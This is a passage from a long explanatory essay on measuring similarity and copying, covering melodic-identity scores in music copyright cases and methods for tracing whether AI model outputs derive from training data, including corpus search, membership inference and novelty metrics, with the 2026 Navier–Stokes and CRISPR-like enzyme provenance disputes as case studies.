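Seven of the eight notes in each figure match, so the PMI is 87.5 percent. Without the gaps, only the first six match, and the PMI falls to 75 percent. The program's alignment depends on how heavily it penalizes gaps, and somebody has to choose that penalty.

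Both figures are far above the cutoff, yet the Ninth Circuit ruled for Katy Perry because the shared notes were too ordinary to protect. PMI weights a common run down the scale the same as an unusual leap. It also ignores which notes matter most to the tune, a fault Reynolds found in experts who count notes.

PMI does at least measure something that people hear. When Yuan and colleagues played bare melodies to listeners and asked how similar they were, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with PMI, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. With the full recordings, the correlation was 0.41.

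### How the programs scored

The 40 cases date from 1915 to 2018. Thirty are American, and the others come from Japan, China, Taiwan, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Courts found no infringement in 22 of the 40, so any program's score should be compared with the 22 correct answers it would get by always answering "no infringement".

With the best cutoff, PMI matched the court decisions in 30 of the 40 cases. It identified 14 of the 18 infringements and 16 of the 22 songs that courts had cleared. Yuan and colleagues also tried Musly, a program that compares the sound of whole recordings, mainly their tone color, and ignores the tune. Musly matched the decisions in 27 cases.

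Earlier studies reported better results on fewer cases. Müllensiefen and Pendzich (2009) compared the intervals between successive notes and weighted them using a database of 14,063 pop songs. The best version of their program matched 18 of 20 decisions. Savage and colleagues matched 16 of the same 20 with PMI, which needs no database.

| Method | Agreement with the courts |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no infringement" | 22 of 40 (55%) |
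| Müllensiefen and Pendzich, weighted intervals | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Savage and colleagues, PMI | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Yuan and colleagues, PMI with the best cutoff | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Yuan and colleagues, PMI with the 2018 cutoff | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| Yuan and colleagues, Musly with the best cutoff | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| Yuan and colleagues, Musly with an earlier cutoff | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Individual listeners, full audio | 57.9% on average |
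| Pooled listener ratings, full audio | 83% |

The higher scores partly reflect choices that researchers made after seeing the answers. The 44.6 percent cutoff gives 30 correct answers on the 40 cases, but it is the cutoff that worked best on those same cases. Yuan and colleagues report in a note that the 50 percent cutoff from 2018 gives 27 correct answers and a 46.8 percent cutoff from their own pilot study gives 28. Even these scores may be too high, since some of the cases used to set the older cutoffs are also among the 40.

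A single note can change whether a melody counts as infringing. For the 12-note and 14-note melodies, 6 identical notes would give a PMI of 46.2 percent, which is infringement under the newest cutoff but not under either of the older ones. Müllensiefen and Pendzich picked the best of several versions of a program, which has a similar effect to picking the best cutoff, so their 18 out of 20 is probably optimistic too.

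Musly's similarity scores had almost no relationship to how similar listeners found the songs, with correlations of 0.07 for full recordings and 0.04 for bare melodies. But with a well-chosen cutoff, Musly agreed with the courts in 27 of the 40 cases, as many as PMI did with its 2018 cutoff. A score of 27 is therefore weak evidence that a program has detected anything a listener would call similarity. With the cutoff from the pilot study, Musly got 24, two more than answering "no" in every case would get.

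### Listeners, alone and together

Yuan and colleagues also asked 51 people to judge whether the later song in each pair infringed. Twenty-eight heard excerpts from the recordings, averaging 25 seconds, and the other 23 heard only the melodies, played on a synthesized piano, and read the lyrics separately. All 51 read instructions adapted from those given to American juries, then rated the similarity of each pair from one to five before giving a verdict.

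People who heard the recordings agreed with the courts 57.9 percent of the time, barely more than the 55 percent they would have scored by always answering no. Agreement was 57.5 percent for melodies alone. For lyrics alone it was 51.5 percent, no better than chance. Musicians did about as well as everyone else, which fits the doubts about expert listeners, but there were only 11 of them.

When pooled, the same people's ratings of the full recordings could match the courts in 83 percent of cases. The explanation has more to do with how readily people suspected infringement than with the wisdom of crowds. Most listeners were reluctant to accuse anyone. Suppose that 40 percent of listeners suspect infringement in each pair where a court found it, and only 20 percent in each pair where a court did not. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the average listener agrees with the courts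 just 60 percent of the time. A researcher with the pooled answers can match the courts in every case by classifying a pair as infringing when more than 30 percent of listeners suspect it.

So the listeners could rank the pairs better than they could judge them. However, the 83 percent depends on a favorable cutoff, and it is only about three cases better than PMI, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence with 40 cases. It also doesn't show that juries are accurate, because although jurors pool their opinions when they deliberate, nobody adjusts their threshold afterwards.

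### Easy pairs and hard pairs

In their pilot study, Yuan and colleagues included pairs that nobody had ever disputed, made by matching a defendant's song with a plaintiff's song from a different case. Listeners were right about almost all of these random pairs, but only 50 to 60 percent of the disputed ones. The researchers left the random pairs out of the larger experiment because they were so easy.

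Testing a similarity measure on random pairs can make it look good. The test is worth running because a measure that fails it is useless, but passing it is very little evidence that the measure works on disputed cases. If half of a test consists of random pairs that everyone gets right and the other half consists of disputed pairs, someone who guesses on the disputed half will still score about 75 percent.

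The disputes that reach a final court decision are also mostly uncertain ones, because people with an obviously good claim tend to get a settlement and people with an obviously bad one tend to give up. *Harumaki Gohan v. Mori*, from Japan, is in the set of 40 only because the publisher, unusually, admitted infringement in public. Its two chorus melodies are identical, with a PMI of 100 percent. Every method would have scored better if more such cases had gone to court. The low scores may therefore understate how well these methods would do on ordinary accusations, though courts need help with the uncertain ones.

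### What a court decision is evidence of

All these studies score their methods against court decisions, which they treat as the ground truth. But courts decide whether there was infringement, which depends only partly on similarity. In *Selle v. Gibb*, for example, the matching notes that Parsons counted in the two openings would give a PMI of about 65 percent, although Parsons also required the notes to match in position, which PMI does not. The Bee Gees won on the question of access. A program that compares only notes and classifies this pair as infringing is therefore marked wrong, even if it measured the similarity perfectly.

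*Vargas v. Pfizer* (2005) was a similar case, about the drum pattern in a painkiller advertisement. The advertisement's pattern was nearly identical to the one it allegedly copied, down to the sounds of the drums. The judge dismissed the claim because the pattern was so common that the advertisement's composer might well have come up with it independently.

In other cases, the decision may be wrong. *Williams v. Gaye* is labeled an infringement in the set, despite the dissent and the criticism that followed. Yuan and colleagues calculated that the two songs' "signature phrases", which the Gaye family's expert had emphasized, are 45 percent identical. Two random melodies drawn from the same scales would be at least that similar about one time in five. The cutoff that worked best for the 40 cases is almost exactly 45 percent, so two short phrases can reach it by chance.

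Researchers can avoid relying on court cases by making pairs of songs whose relationship is known from the start. In *Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach*, Hwang and Hwang (2024) plan to compose five piano tracks and alter the melody, rhythm and chords of each by about 0, 30, 50 or 100 percent. Listeners would then say whether a pair sounded plagiarized and how similar it was. The experiment, which has not yet reported results, would show which changes matter most to listeners, something no set of court cases can show cleanly. To measure how often people suspect copying where there was none, it would also need tracks that different composers had written independently.

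### The same tune on other instruments

An experiment by Lund (2011) came closer to this kind of control. Lund had people judge the disputed melodies from two cases, *Swirsky v. Carey* and *Gaste v. Kaiserman*, in arrangements that changed the tempo, key and instruments but kept the melodies the same. According to Begault and colleagues, people found the same two melodies more similar when both were in the same style than when the styles differed.

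The result supports the worry raised in the "Blurred Lines" appeal that jurors who hear recordings may react to the performance. They may hear copying in two unrelated songs that share a beat and a synthesizer sound, or miss a copied tune because a different band plays it. Lund recommended letting experts help jurors with their overall judgment, having jurors answer specific questions on special verdict forms, and playing them several versions of each song.

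In the later study, however, ratings of full recordings predicted past decisions better than ratings of bare melodies did. Yuan and colleagues had expected melodies to do best, because courts have traditionally put melody first. They mention the result in connection with the debate over whether juries should hear recordings, but it is weak support for letting them. If judges and juries are swayed by instruments and style, listeners who are swayed in the same way will predict their decisions well, including the mistaken ones. Full recordings also contain lyrics and other material that was legitimately at issue in some cases, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

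The George Harrison case shows why the notes alone are still worth examining, because an ordinary listener could easily have missed the similarity between the two melodies. Listeners who heard the recordings of "He's So Fine" and "My Sweet Lord" rated their similarity below 2 out of 5. But more than half of the notes in the melodies are identical, and the judge who found Harrison liable called the two the same song with different words.

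### A traced photograph and a "not similar" verdict

In a case about a tattoo, the Ninth Circuit is reconsidering how much an ordinary person's impression should count. In 1989 Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the trumpeter Miles Davis with a finger to his lips. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, traced a copy of the photograph, made a stencil from the tracing and tattooed the image on a friend's arm. Her shop described the result online as "100% exactly the same as the reference". In 2024 a jury found that the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph.

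On January 2, 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel let the verdict stand in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*. The jury had apparently decided the case on the intrinsic test, which is based on an ordinary person's impression, and the court is reluctant to second-guess juries on that test. That settled the appeal, so the panel did not consider the extrinsic test.

Two of the three judges agreed only because precedent required it, and would otherwise have ruled for Sedlik. Judge Kim Wardlaw argued that the court should consider dropping the intrinsic test, which requires jurors to compare the "total concept and feel" of the works. The Copyright Act says that concepts are not protected, and the feel of a work can come from parts that anybody may use. Judge Anthony Johnstone traced the phrase to a 1970 case about greeting cards, where it meant a particular arrangement of words and pictures. He argued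 that the test had lost its legal content over time, although "a jury's job is to find facts, not feelings". He also noted that the Ninth Circuit had never reversed a jury's finding of no infringement under the test.

*Sedlik* is also a rare case in which nobody disputes the copying. A study like the one by Yuan and colleagues would still count it as "no infringement" and would lower a program's score for detecting how closely the tattoo follows the photograph.

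On June 9, an order by Chief Judge Murguia (2026) in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* vacated the panel's opinion and sent the case to a larger group of the court's judges. The Motion Picture Association filed its *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) on June 30. The association represents the big film studios, which both bring and defend against copyright suits. Its brief formally supports neither side, but it opposes Sedlik's request to abolish the intrinsic test. It proposes that jurors instead consider the works' total "artistic effect" or "artistic impression", which would remove the conflict with the Copyright Act.

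In its brief, the Motion Picture Association grants that the jury may have been wrong. It argues that a tattoo of a photograph, which only the jurors saw in person, is a poor guide to films or songs, and that audiences experience a work as a whole, so a test that only compares parts can miss what was taken. Those points are reasonable, but the association also says that the test works in the vast majority of cases, and supports this with half a century of use and a few examples rather than any measurement. For music, the existing measurements show two problems that rewording the test would not fix. Lund's listeners changed their minds when the instruments changed, and the listeners in the 40-case study leaned toward finding no infringement. That tendency matters more in the Ninth Circuit than elsewhere, because a "no" on the intrinsic test is enough to defeat a plaintiff there.

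Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that Sedlik's lawyer urged the larger panel at a late September hearing to end the intrinsic test. Law Disrupted's *Major Change in Copyright Law?* describes an alternative in which judges would first decide which parts of a work are protected, and jurors would then decide only about the copying. The court had not ruled by early December 2026. If it drops the intrinsic test, music cases there will depend more on the analysis of notes, chords and rhythms, and therefore on experts whose accuracy nobody has measured.

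## Finding out what the model had access to

The court decided *Selle v. Gibb* on the question of access, and an inquiry into a model should also start with whether the earlier work could have reached the model. It could have done so by at least five routes, and the company that built the model usually holds most of the records.

| Route | What can arrive by it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Web pages, books, code, recordings | Search the data if they are open; otherwise rely on disclosure, cutoff dates and membership inference |
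| Later training | Expert answers, graded problems, sometimes users' conversations | The developer's records of each dataset, and the terms of the user's account |
| Prompt | Anything a user typed or attached, and any hidden instructions | The complete prompt |
| Search tools | Pages the model retrieves while it works | Logs of searches and retrieved pages, with the date of any stored copies |
| Human guidance | Hints, the choice of problem, the choice of which attempts to continue | Every message from a person, including those sent during failed attempts |

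Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then train the model further on smaller, more specialized datasets.

Human guidance is the easiest route to overlook because it can convey an idea without any of the source's wording. A mathematician who suggests adding an outside force to an equation may pass on in a few words an idea that took someone else years to find, and no text search will find it.

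### Searching an open corpus

A few developers publish the data their models trained on, so anyone can look for a source directly. Reading a trillion tokens from start to finish for every query would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index based on a suffix array, which lists every tail of a text in alphabetical order. The mill tune from the five-step scale, E G A G F D E C, has eight tails:

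| Tail, in alphabetical order | Starts at note |
|---|---|
| A G F D E C | 3 |
| C | 8 |
| D E C | 6 |
| E C | 7 |
| E G A G F D E C | 1 |
| F D E C | 5 |
| G A G F D E C | 2 |
| G F D E C | 4 |

The suffix array stores only the starting positions, in this order. Tails that begin with the same notes are next to each other, so a program can find every G by locating only the first and last lines that begin with G. It finds each by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps even for a trillion tokens. The number of lines from the first to the last is the count, and the program can use the stored positions to find the documents.

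The infini-gram index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its position, or about seven terabytes for a trillion tokens. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and Choi (2025) use a compressed index only 44 percent the size of the original text, and search it for test questions that leaked into training data. Speed isn't much of an obstacle either, since *Cascade* (2026) reports searches about 33 times as fast as infini-gram's on a sample of one open corpus.

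*OLMoTrace* (2025) applies the infini-gram index to a model's output. For each position in the output, the program finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data, then drops any run that lies inside a longer one. Suppose the training data contain only the mill tune and the ferry tune (C C D E G E D C), and the output is the splice E G A G G E D C. The program returns E G A G from the mill tune and G E D C from the ferry tune, which shows where the two were joined.

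A match shows that the passage was in the data, but not that the model drew on it. A common phrase will match thousands of documents, most of which had no particular influence on the output.

Exact search also misses altered copies. When the mill tune moves up a whole tone to F♯ A B A G E F♯ D, its longest match with either training tune is two notes. Code has the same problem, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. OLMoTrace did better than another method, HST, on passages of seven tokens. On passages of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than HST on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Longer passages contain more renamed identifiers, and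 each one breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share.

*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a tool that searches trillion-token collections and can match text despite inserted words, deleted words and substitutes with similar meanings. It should find a lightly edited sentence, but probably not a translation or a completely rewritten proof. No search can find a source in data that the developer did not list. An empty result from an exact search therefore rules out little more than a verbatim source in that corpus.

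### When the data are closed

The companies that develop the strongest models do not publish their training data, so outsiders depend on what they disclose. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary can show that a developer used a certain kind of source, but it will rarely show whether a particular song or proof was included.

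A training cutoff date can be more useful. The developer added no new material to the pretraining data after that date, so a work that didn't exist by then can't have been in it. The relevant date for the work is when its author first shared it, which may be long before publication, since drafts and talks can end up online. A cutoff also doesn't rule out access by other routes. For example, a model with a January cutoff may train on users' conversations in June and search the web in July.

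Researchers can also compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop on the later problems suggests that the model had trained on the earlier ones, although the later problems may be harder.

### Guessing from the model's behavior

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behavior whether a given item was in its training data. The simplest version relies on models' tendency to predict texts they were trained on slightly better than other texts. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) traces membership inference to Shokri and colleagues, who trained imitations of the target model with and without the item and compared their outputs. Training such imitations of today's largest models would cost far too much. The difference in prediction has also shrunk, because developers now train larger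 models on more data in fewer passes, so each item affects the model less.

Researchers call these methods attacks and often score them by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random training item above a random item from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

*CheckMIABench* (2026) compares texts that a model had trained on by a certain step with texts from the same collection that it had not yet reached. Using the same collection is a good control because if the outside texts came from a later year, for example, an attack could score well just by detecting newer topics. No attack scored significantly above 0.5 on any of the Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, one attack on the smallest model caught about two and a half times as many training texts as guessing would,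 but the advantage shrank on larger models.

In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), standard attacks on later training had AUCs of only about 0.56 to 0.59, even though developers often go over a small dataset several times at this stage, which might seem to make detection easier. The paper offers its own method as an improvement. The best standard attack caught 17.5 percent of the training texts at a 10 percent false alarm rate. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 suspect texts were in training. The attack would flag 175 of those and 100 of the others, so a flagged text would have a 64 percent chance of having been in training, up from 50 percent before the test.

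*Anchored or Drifting* (Łapacz and Pawlak, 2026) improves attacks that try to detect whether an item was in a model's training data. The method repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next input. If the process starts from a training item, the outputs stay fairly close to it; otherwise they drift away. Adding this signal roughly doubled the share of training items that attacks caught at a 1 percent false alarm rate, and it helped in 118 of 122 combinations of attack and model. It worked best on small image models trained for the study, with 400 passes over at most 10,000 images. For these models, the share caught at a 5 percent false alarm rate rose from 43 to 99 percent.

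The method therefore seems powerful when memorization is heavy, but a large language model rarely memorizes much of any one text among the trillions of tokens in its training data. The method's results on language models may also be somewhat inflated, because the texts in that test set from outside the training data shared unusually few short word sequences with it.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) is also more hopeful. Its attack gives a model the opening of a text suspected of being in the training data, then measures how many short word sequences in the model's continuation match the original. It needs only the model's text output, so it can work on a closed model. In the strongest cases, though, the model is reproducing the text. If a model recites a long, distinctive passage that it didn't get from the prompt or a search tool,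 that is much better evidence that it was trained on the passage than any of these scores.

Some researchers instead use dataset inference, which pools weak signals from many items. A newspaper could use it to investigate whether a model was trained on its archive, but it won't help a songwriter with one song. Anyone testing a single item in a closed model also doesn't know how often unrelated items score as high, which was Parsons's problem in the Bee Gees case. That rate is difficult to measure because the tester can't easily be sure that a comparison text was outside the training data.

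### What access is worth as evidence

Proof of access would have helped Selle a great deal, but it is much weaker evidence against a model trained on a large part of the internet. Suppose that 95 percent of the songs anyone might accuse a model of copying are in its training data, and that it has no other source. Every song it copied is in the data, but so are about 95 percent of those it did not copy. Learning that a particular song was in the data multiplies the odds of copying by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If a songwriter who did not copy an obscure demo had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having heard it, proof that the songwriter heard it would multiply the odds of copying by about 1,000.

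Absence is much stronger evidence, because a model cannot copy something that never reached it in any form. The likeness must then come from coincidence, a common source, or the model's own ability to work out the result. But it is hard to establish that the material didn't reach the model by any route.

In an early 2026 exercise called First Proof, a group of mathematicians gave AI models ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. The models solved two, and a nearly identical proof for one of those already existed. In Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?*, one of the mathematicians says the models did best on problems close to ones already solved in the literature. On that mathematician's own problem, the models followed the outline of an easier published version. Keeping the solutions secret was therefore not enough to show that a model had to find the method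 itself.

### The forced Navier–Stokes result

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a fluid that starts at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on a similar approach with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, by August 15 they had a result with an outside force for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

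Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, throughout the project. He says few other people were working on smooth forcing, and that OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether its model had trained on his sessions. He grew more suspicious because OpenAI began its effort on September 1, after hearing a rumor that both sides now connect to his work with Alpöge. Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing anyone, but he has called for an independent investigation.

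OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denies that the company's researchers or agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its public release. OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents all four versions of the official problem, two of which allow an outside force. The agents first solved the Euler problem without an outside force, which is a different result from the pair's. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began.

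Quanta Magazine reports that both teams also relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the forcing strategy. The European Mathematical Society (2026) says that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to theirs and Fan Zheng's, and that OpenAI's paper cites them. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. So the shared use of forcing is weak evidence that anything came from Buckmaster's drafts, especially since OpenAI had assigned agents to the forced versions anyway.

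Human guidance clearly played some part. OpenAI learned from the rumor that major problems might be within reach, which is useful when deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on computing. Its staff then chose which problem to concentrate on and passed ideas between groups of agents. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares this role to a bumblebee's cross-pollination. The agents therefore had more than the problem statement to work from, though none of this shows that the staff knew what was in Buckmaster's drafts.

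Later training is the least settled route. OpenAI began training the model on August 28 and switched to a further-trained version during the effort, so a pretraining cutoff would not exclude the August drafts. In its announcement, OpenAI called it unlikely that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out. Days later, a spokesperson told Australia's ABC it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system. Quoting that statement, the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) asked about the earlier work, and why OpenAI could now be certain when it had not been before. Those are fair questions, but the two months include the August 15 breakthrough, so the statement, if correct, excludes the most valuable drafts and leaves only the preliminary ones.

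On the public evidence, the published work and the rumor explain the resemblance at least as well as leaked drafts would. An independent auditor could go further with these records:

- Lists of the data used to train the model and its predecessors, and the data settings on Buckmaster's account. Live Science reports that it is unclear whether he had an enterprise agreement.
- Every prompt from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge the prompts.
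- The agents' messages and page requests, which would show when the key steps first appeared and what the agents had just read.
- Buckmaster's dated drafts. An odd choice or mistake that occurs in both the drafts and the proof, but not in the published work, would be much better evidence of copying than the shared strategy.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

The same month, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system is associated with an array of repeated DNA sequences, a pattern similar to that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that an agent spotted the repeats by eye.

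Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

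If both of Anthropic's statements are true, they rule out the most obvious ways the Copenhagen conversations could have led to the discovery. Coincidence is also more plausible here than it would be if two songs shared a long melody. The enzyme system already exists in the viral DNA, so two teams searching the same databases for odd repeats could both find it. If both teams had made the same arbitrary choices, such as grouping related proteins in the same unusual way, that would be stronger evidence of a connection.

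Mestre's suspicion about guidance is harder to assess from outside. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude made the discovery "autonomously", with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The News International's *Anthropic reveals how Claude AI helped discover novel CRISPR-like enzyme* (2026) likewise describes roughly 950 agents working under high-level human direction. High-level direction could mean an instruction to look for anything strange in viral DNA, or an instruction to examine one family of enzymes for nearby repeats. In the second case, much of the discovery would have come from the person who wrote the instruction, even if that person had never heard of the Copenhagen project.

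The full instructions would show which it was. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* links to the initial prompt for a different project, so readers can see what information Claude started with there. For the enzyme search, an auditor would also need any later messages from staff, the instructions for earlier runs that found nothing, and a record of why the team chose those databases. The auditor could check Anthropic's denial about transcripts against training records and the Copenhagen team's account settings. Mestre's explanation becomes much less likely if the logs show that agents got from a broad instruction to the repeats without further hints. But if the instructions already named the enzyme family, Anthropic's claim of autonomy would be weaker, even if nobody had copied anything.

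## Measuring how close an output is to the training data

Access is weak evidence of copying when a model's training data is vast, so a suspicion of copying has to rest on how closely the output matches a particular training example. The many measures of similarity differ mainly in which changes they ignore, so the same copy can score as a close match on one measure and as entirely new on another.

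### One sentence under three measures

Suppose the training data contain the sentence "The keeper lit the lamp at dusk while ships passed the point". One model produces "The keeper lit a lamp at dusk as ships passed the headland", which changes three of the twelve words. Another produces "While ships passed the point the keeper lit the lamp at dusk", which swaps the two clauses.

| Measure of likeness to the training sentence | Three words changed | Halves swapped |
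|---|---|---|
| Share of 4-grams found in it | 0 of 9 (0%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Longest shared run of words | 3 of 12 (25%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Edit distance, as likeness | 1 − 3/12 (75%) | 1 − 10/12 (17%) |

An n-gram is a run of n words, so a twelve-word sentence contains nine 4-grams. Changing every fourth word breaks all nine, so the first output looks completely new by this measure, although any reader would recognize it. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The first output needs three edits, and the second needs ten because moving five words takes five deletions and five insertions. Percent melodic identity, which also aligns two sequences in order, has the same problem with rearranged phrases.

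A fourth measure compares meanings. A neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, and its training makes passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists, a and b, by cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Both outputs would probably score high against the training sentence, but a sentence that someone else wrote independently about a lighthouse at sunset might too. Embeddings can detect paraphrases and translations, but they are poor at distinguishing them from other texts on the same subject.

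### Pictures and sounds

Exact matching rarely works for images because a generated copy almost never has the same pixels as the original. In *Exploring Musical Roots*, Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) describe two solutions that they later adapted to music. Carlini and colleagues compute an embedding of the whole generated image, find its nearest neighbor in the training data, and count the image as memorized if the distance is below a cutoff. Somepalli and colleagues divide the embeddings into pieces and compare the corresponding pieces. They estimated that at least 1.88 percent of the images they generated with Stable Diffusion copied training images.

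Whether to compare whole outputs or pieces of them matters when only part of an output is copied, as in the generated living room with a real painting on its wall. If we compare whole pictures, the sofa and carpet dilute the match. Comparing pieces can find the painting, but it takes many more comparisons, which creates more chances of an accidental match. The same choice arises with songs, where an output might take only four seconds from a recording.

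### Scoring what cannot be found

A novelty score reverses the question and measures how much of an output is missing from a reference collection. The simplest version uses n-grams of one length:

n-gram novelty = n-grams in the output that never occur in the collection ÷ all n-grams in the output

McCoy and colleagues applied RAVEN, an early set of such analyses, to GPT-2 and other models. According to *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), they found that GPT-2 copied large chunks of its training data and had trouble staying coherent where its n-grams were most novel. Merrill and colleagues later built an index that made such counts practical on the enormous training sets of newer models. They calculated the share of a text's n-grams of a given length that occur word for word in the training set, and compared models' texts with human ones.

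A score of this kind depends heavily on n. Almost every pair of words in an ordinary sentence has occurred somewhere before, and almost no run of twelve has, unless the writer was quoting. The Creativity Index, which Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, avoids choosing one length by adding up the results for several. For each length L, it takes the share of words in the text that belong to no matching run of L or more words:

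L-uniqueness = words in no matching run of at least L words ÷ all words

Creativity Index = sum of the L-uniqueness values, usually for L = 5 to L = 12

If the lighthouse sentence were the whole collection, an exact copy would score 0. The version with three words changed would score 8, the maximum, because it shares no run of five words with the original. The version with its halves swapped shares runs of seven and five words. Its L-uniqueness is 0 at L = 5, 5/12 at L = 6 and L = 7, and 1 at every larger L, so it would score about 5.8.

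DJ Search, the algorithm that finds the matching runs, starts at the first word and adds words until the collection no longer contains the run. It then drops the first word and continues from the same end, since the remaining words are part of a run it has already found. Neither end moves backward, so a 400-word passage needs at most 800 lookups, whereas checking every possible run would take about 80,000. A slower version also accepts close paraphrases, which it finds by comparing word embeddings.

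Lu and colleagues compared books, poems and speeches by professional writers and public figures with texts by ChatGPT and other models of the time. The human texts scored 66.2 percent higher on average, with the gap ranging from 31 percent for poems to 115 percent for speeches. Training models on human preferences lowered their scores by 30.1 percent when only exact matches counted, but by only 8.9 percent when paraphrases counted too, so much of the first drop seems to concern wording. The matches in model texts also came from fewer documents, with about 13 accounting for half the words of a model's text, compared with 41 for a human's.

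They compare language models to DJs who remix existing tracks and skilled authors to composers. The scores are weaker evidence for this comparison than they appear, because a model that writes in a bland, popular style will share many five-word sequences with the web without copying them from any particular source. The score can also wrongly count text as new when the model copied it from private data outside the reference collection.

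### Novelty scores and expert readers

A measure called the "Creativity Index" is worth checking against people's judgments of creativity. Saakyan and colleagues recruited 26 professional writers to read passages closely. Half the passages came from fiction in *The New Yorker*, and half were written by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. The writers made 8,618 judgments of individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it was novel, made sense by itself and fitted its context. The researchers then scored each expression's n-gram novelty by how rarely its words had followed one another in the training data.

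The odds that an expression was judged creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation of n-gram novelty. Still, about 91 percent of judgments on the most novel quarter of expressions were that they were not creative, partly because the writers found only about 7 percent of all expressions novel. The score's errors are more informative. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which one writer admired for its foreshadowing. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a phrase that scored very high on novelty but did not fit its context.

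In the two open models, greater n-gram novelty was associated with a poorer fit to the context, but the human passages showed no such relationship. Ranking a model's outputs by n-gram novelty will therefore tend to turn up its mistakes as well as its inventive writing.

The Creativity Index did better in another of their tests, where it helped predict which of two passages experts preferred. A GPT-5 judge that counted novel expressions did slightly better, and adding the index did not significantly improve the judge's predictions. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found almost no relationship between the index and readers' ratings. In their study, 115 people of mixed backgrounds rated 200 short stories, half written by people and half by recent models such as GPT-5.2, and the index's correlation with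 rated creativity was 0.07. Each story had only about two ratings, which would hide a modest relationship, but probably not a strong one. Llama 3.3 did not work well as a judge there either, since it gave every model-written story a perfect five for creativity, while the human readers rated the two groups about equally.

Padmakumar (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, builds quality into the score by taking the harmonic mean of n-gram novelty and a quality rating:

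combined novelty = 2 × novelty × quality ÷ (novelty + quality)

If the score is the harmonic mean of novelty and quality, gibberish with a novelty of 1 and a quality of 0.1 gets only 0.18, whereas a text with 0.5 on both gets 0.5. Several ways of prompting or sampling a model for more original text raised novelty but lowered quality. Larger models and further training improved the balance between the two.

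This matters less to someone looking for copies, since the quality of a paragraph doesn't show whether the model copied it. To find out how well a measure detects copying, researchers need outputs whose origin they know, or at least a good idea of what scores the measure gives to music or text that nobody copied.

### Searching VampNet's training songs

VampNet is a music generator that continues a recording, adds an introduction to it or fills a gap in it. Barnett and colleagues chose it because they could get both the model and its training data of 795,000 songs. They took 5 million three-second clips from the songs and computed embeddings with two networks, CLAP and CLMR. For each output, they searched for the training clips with the highest cosine similarity to it.

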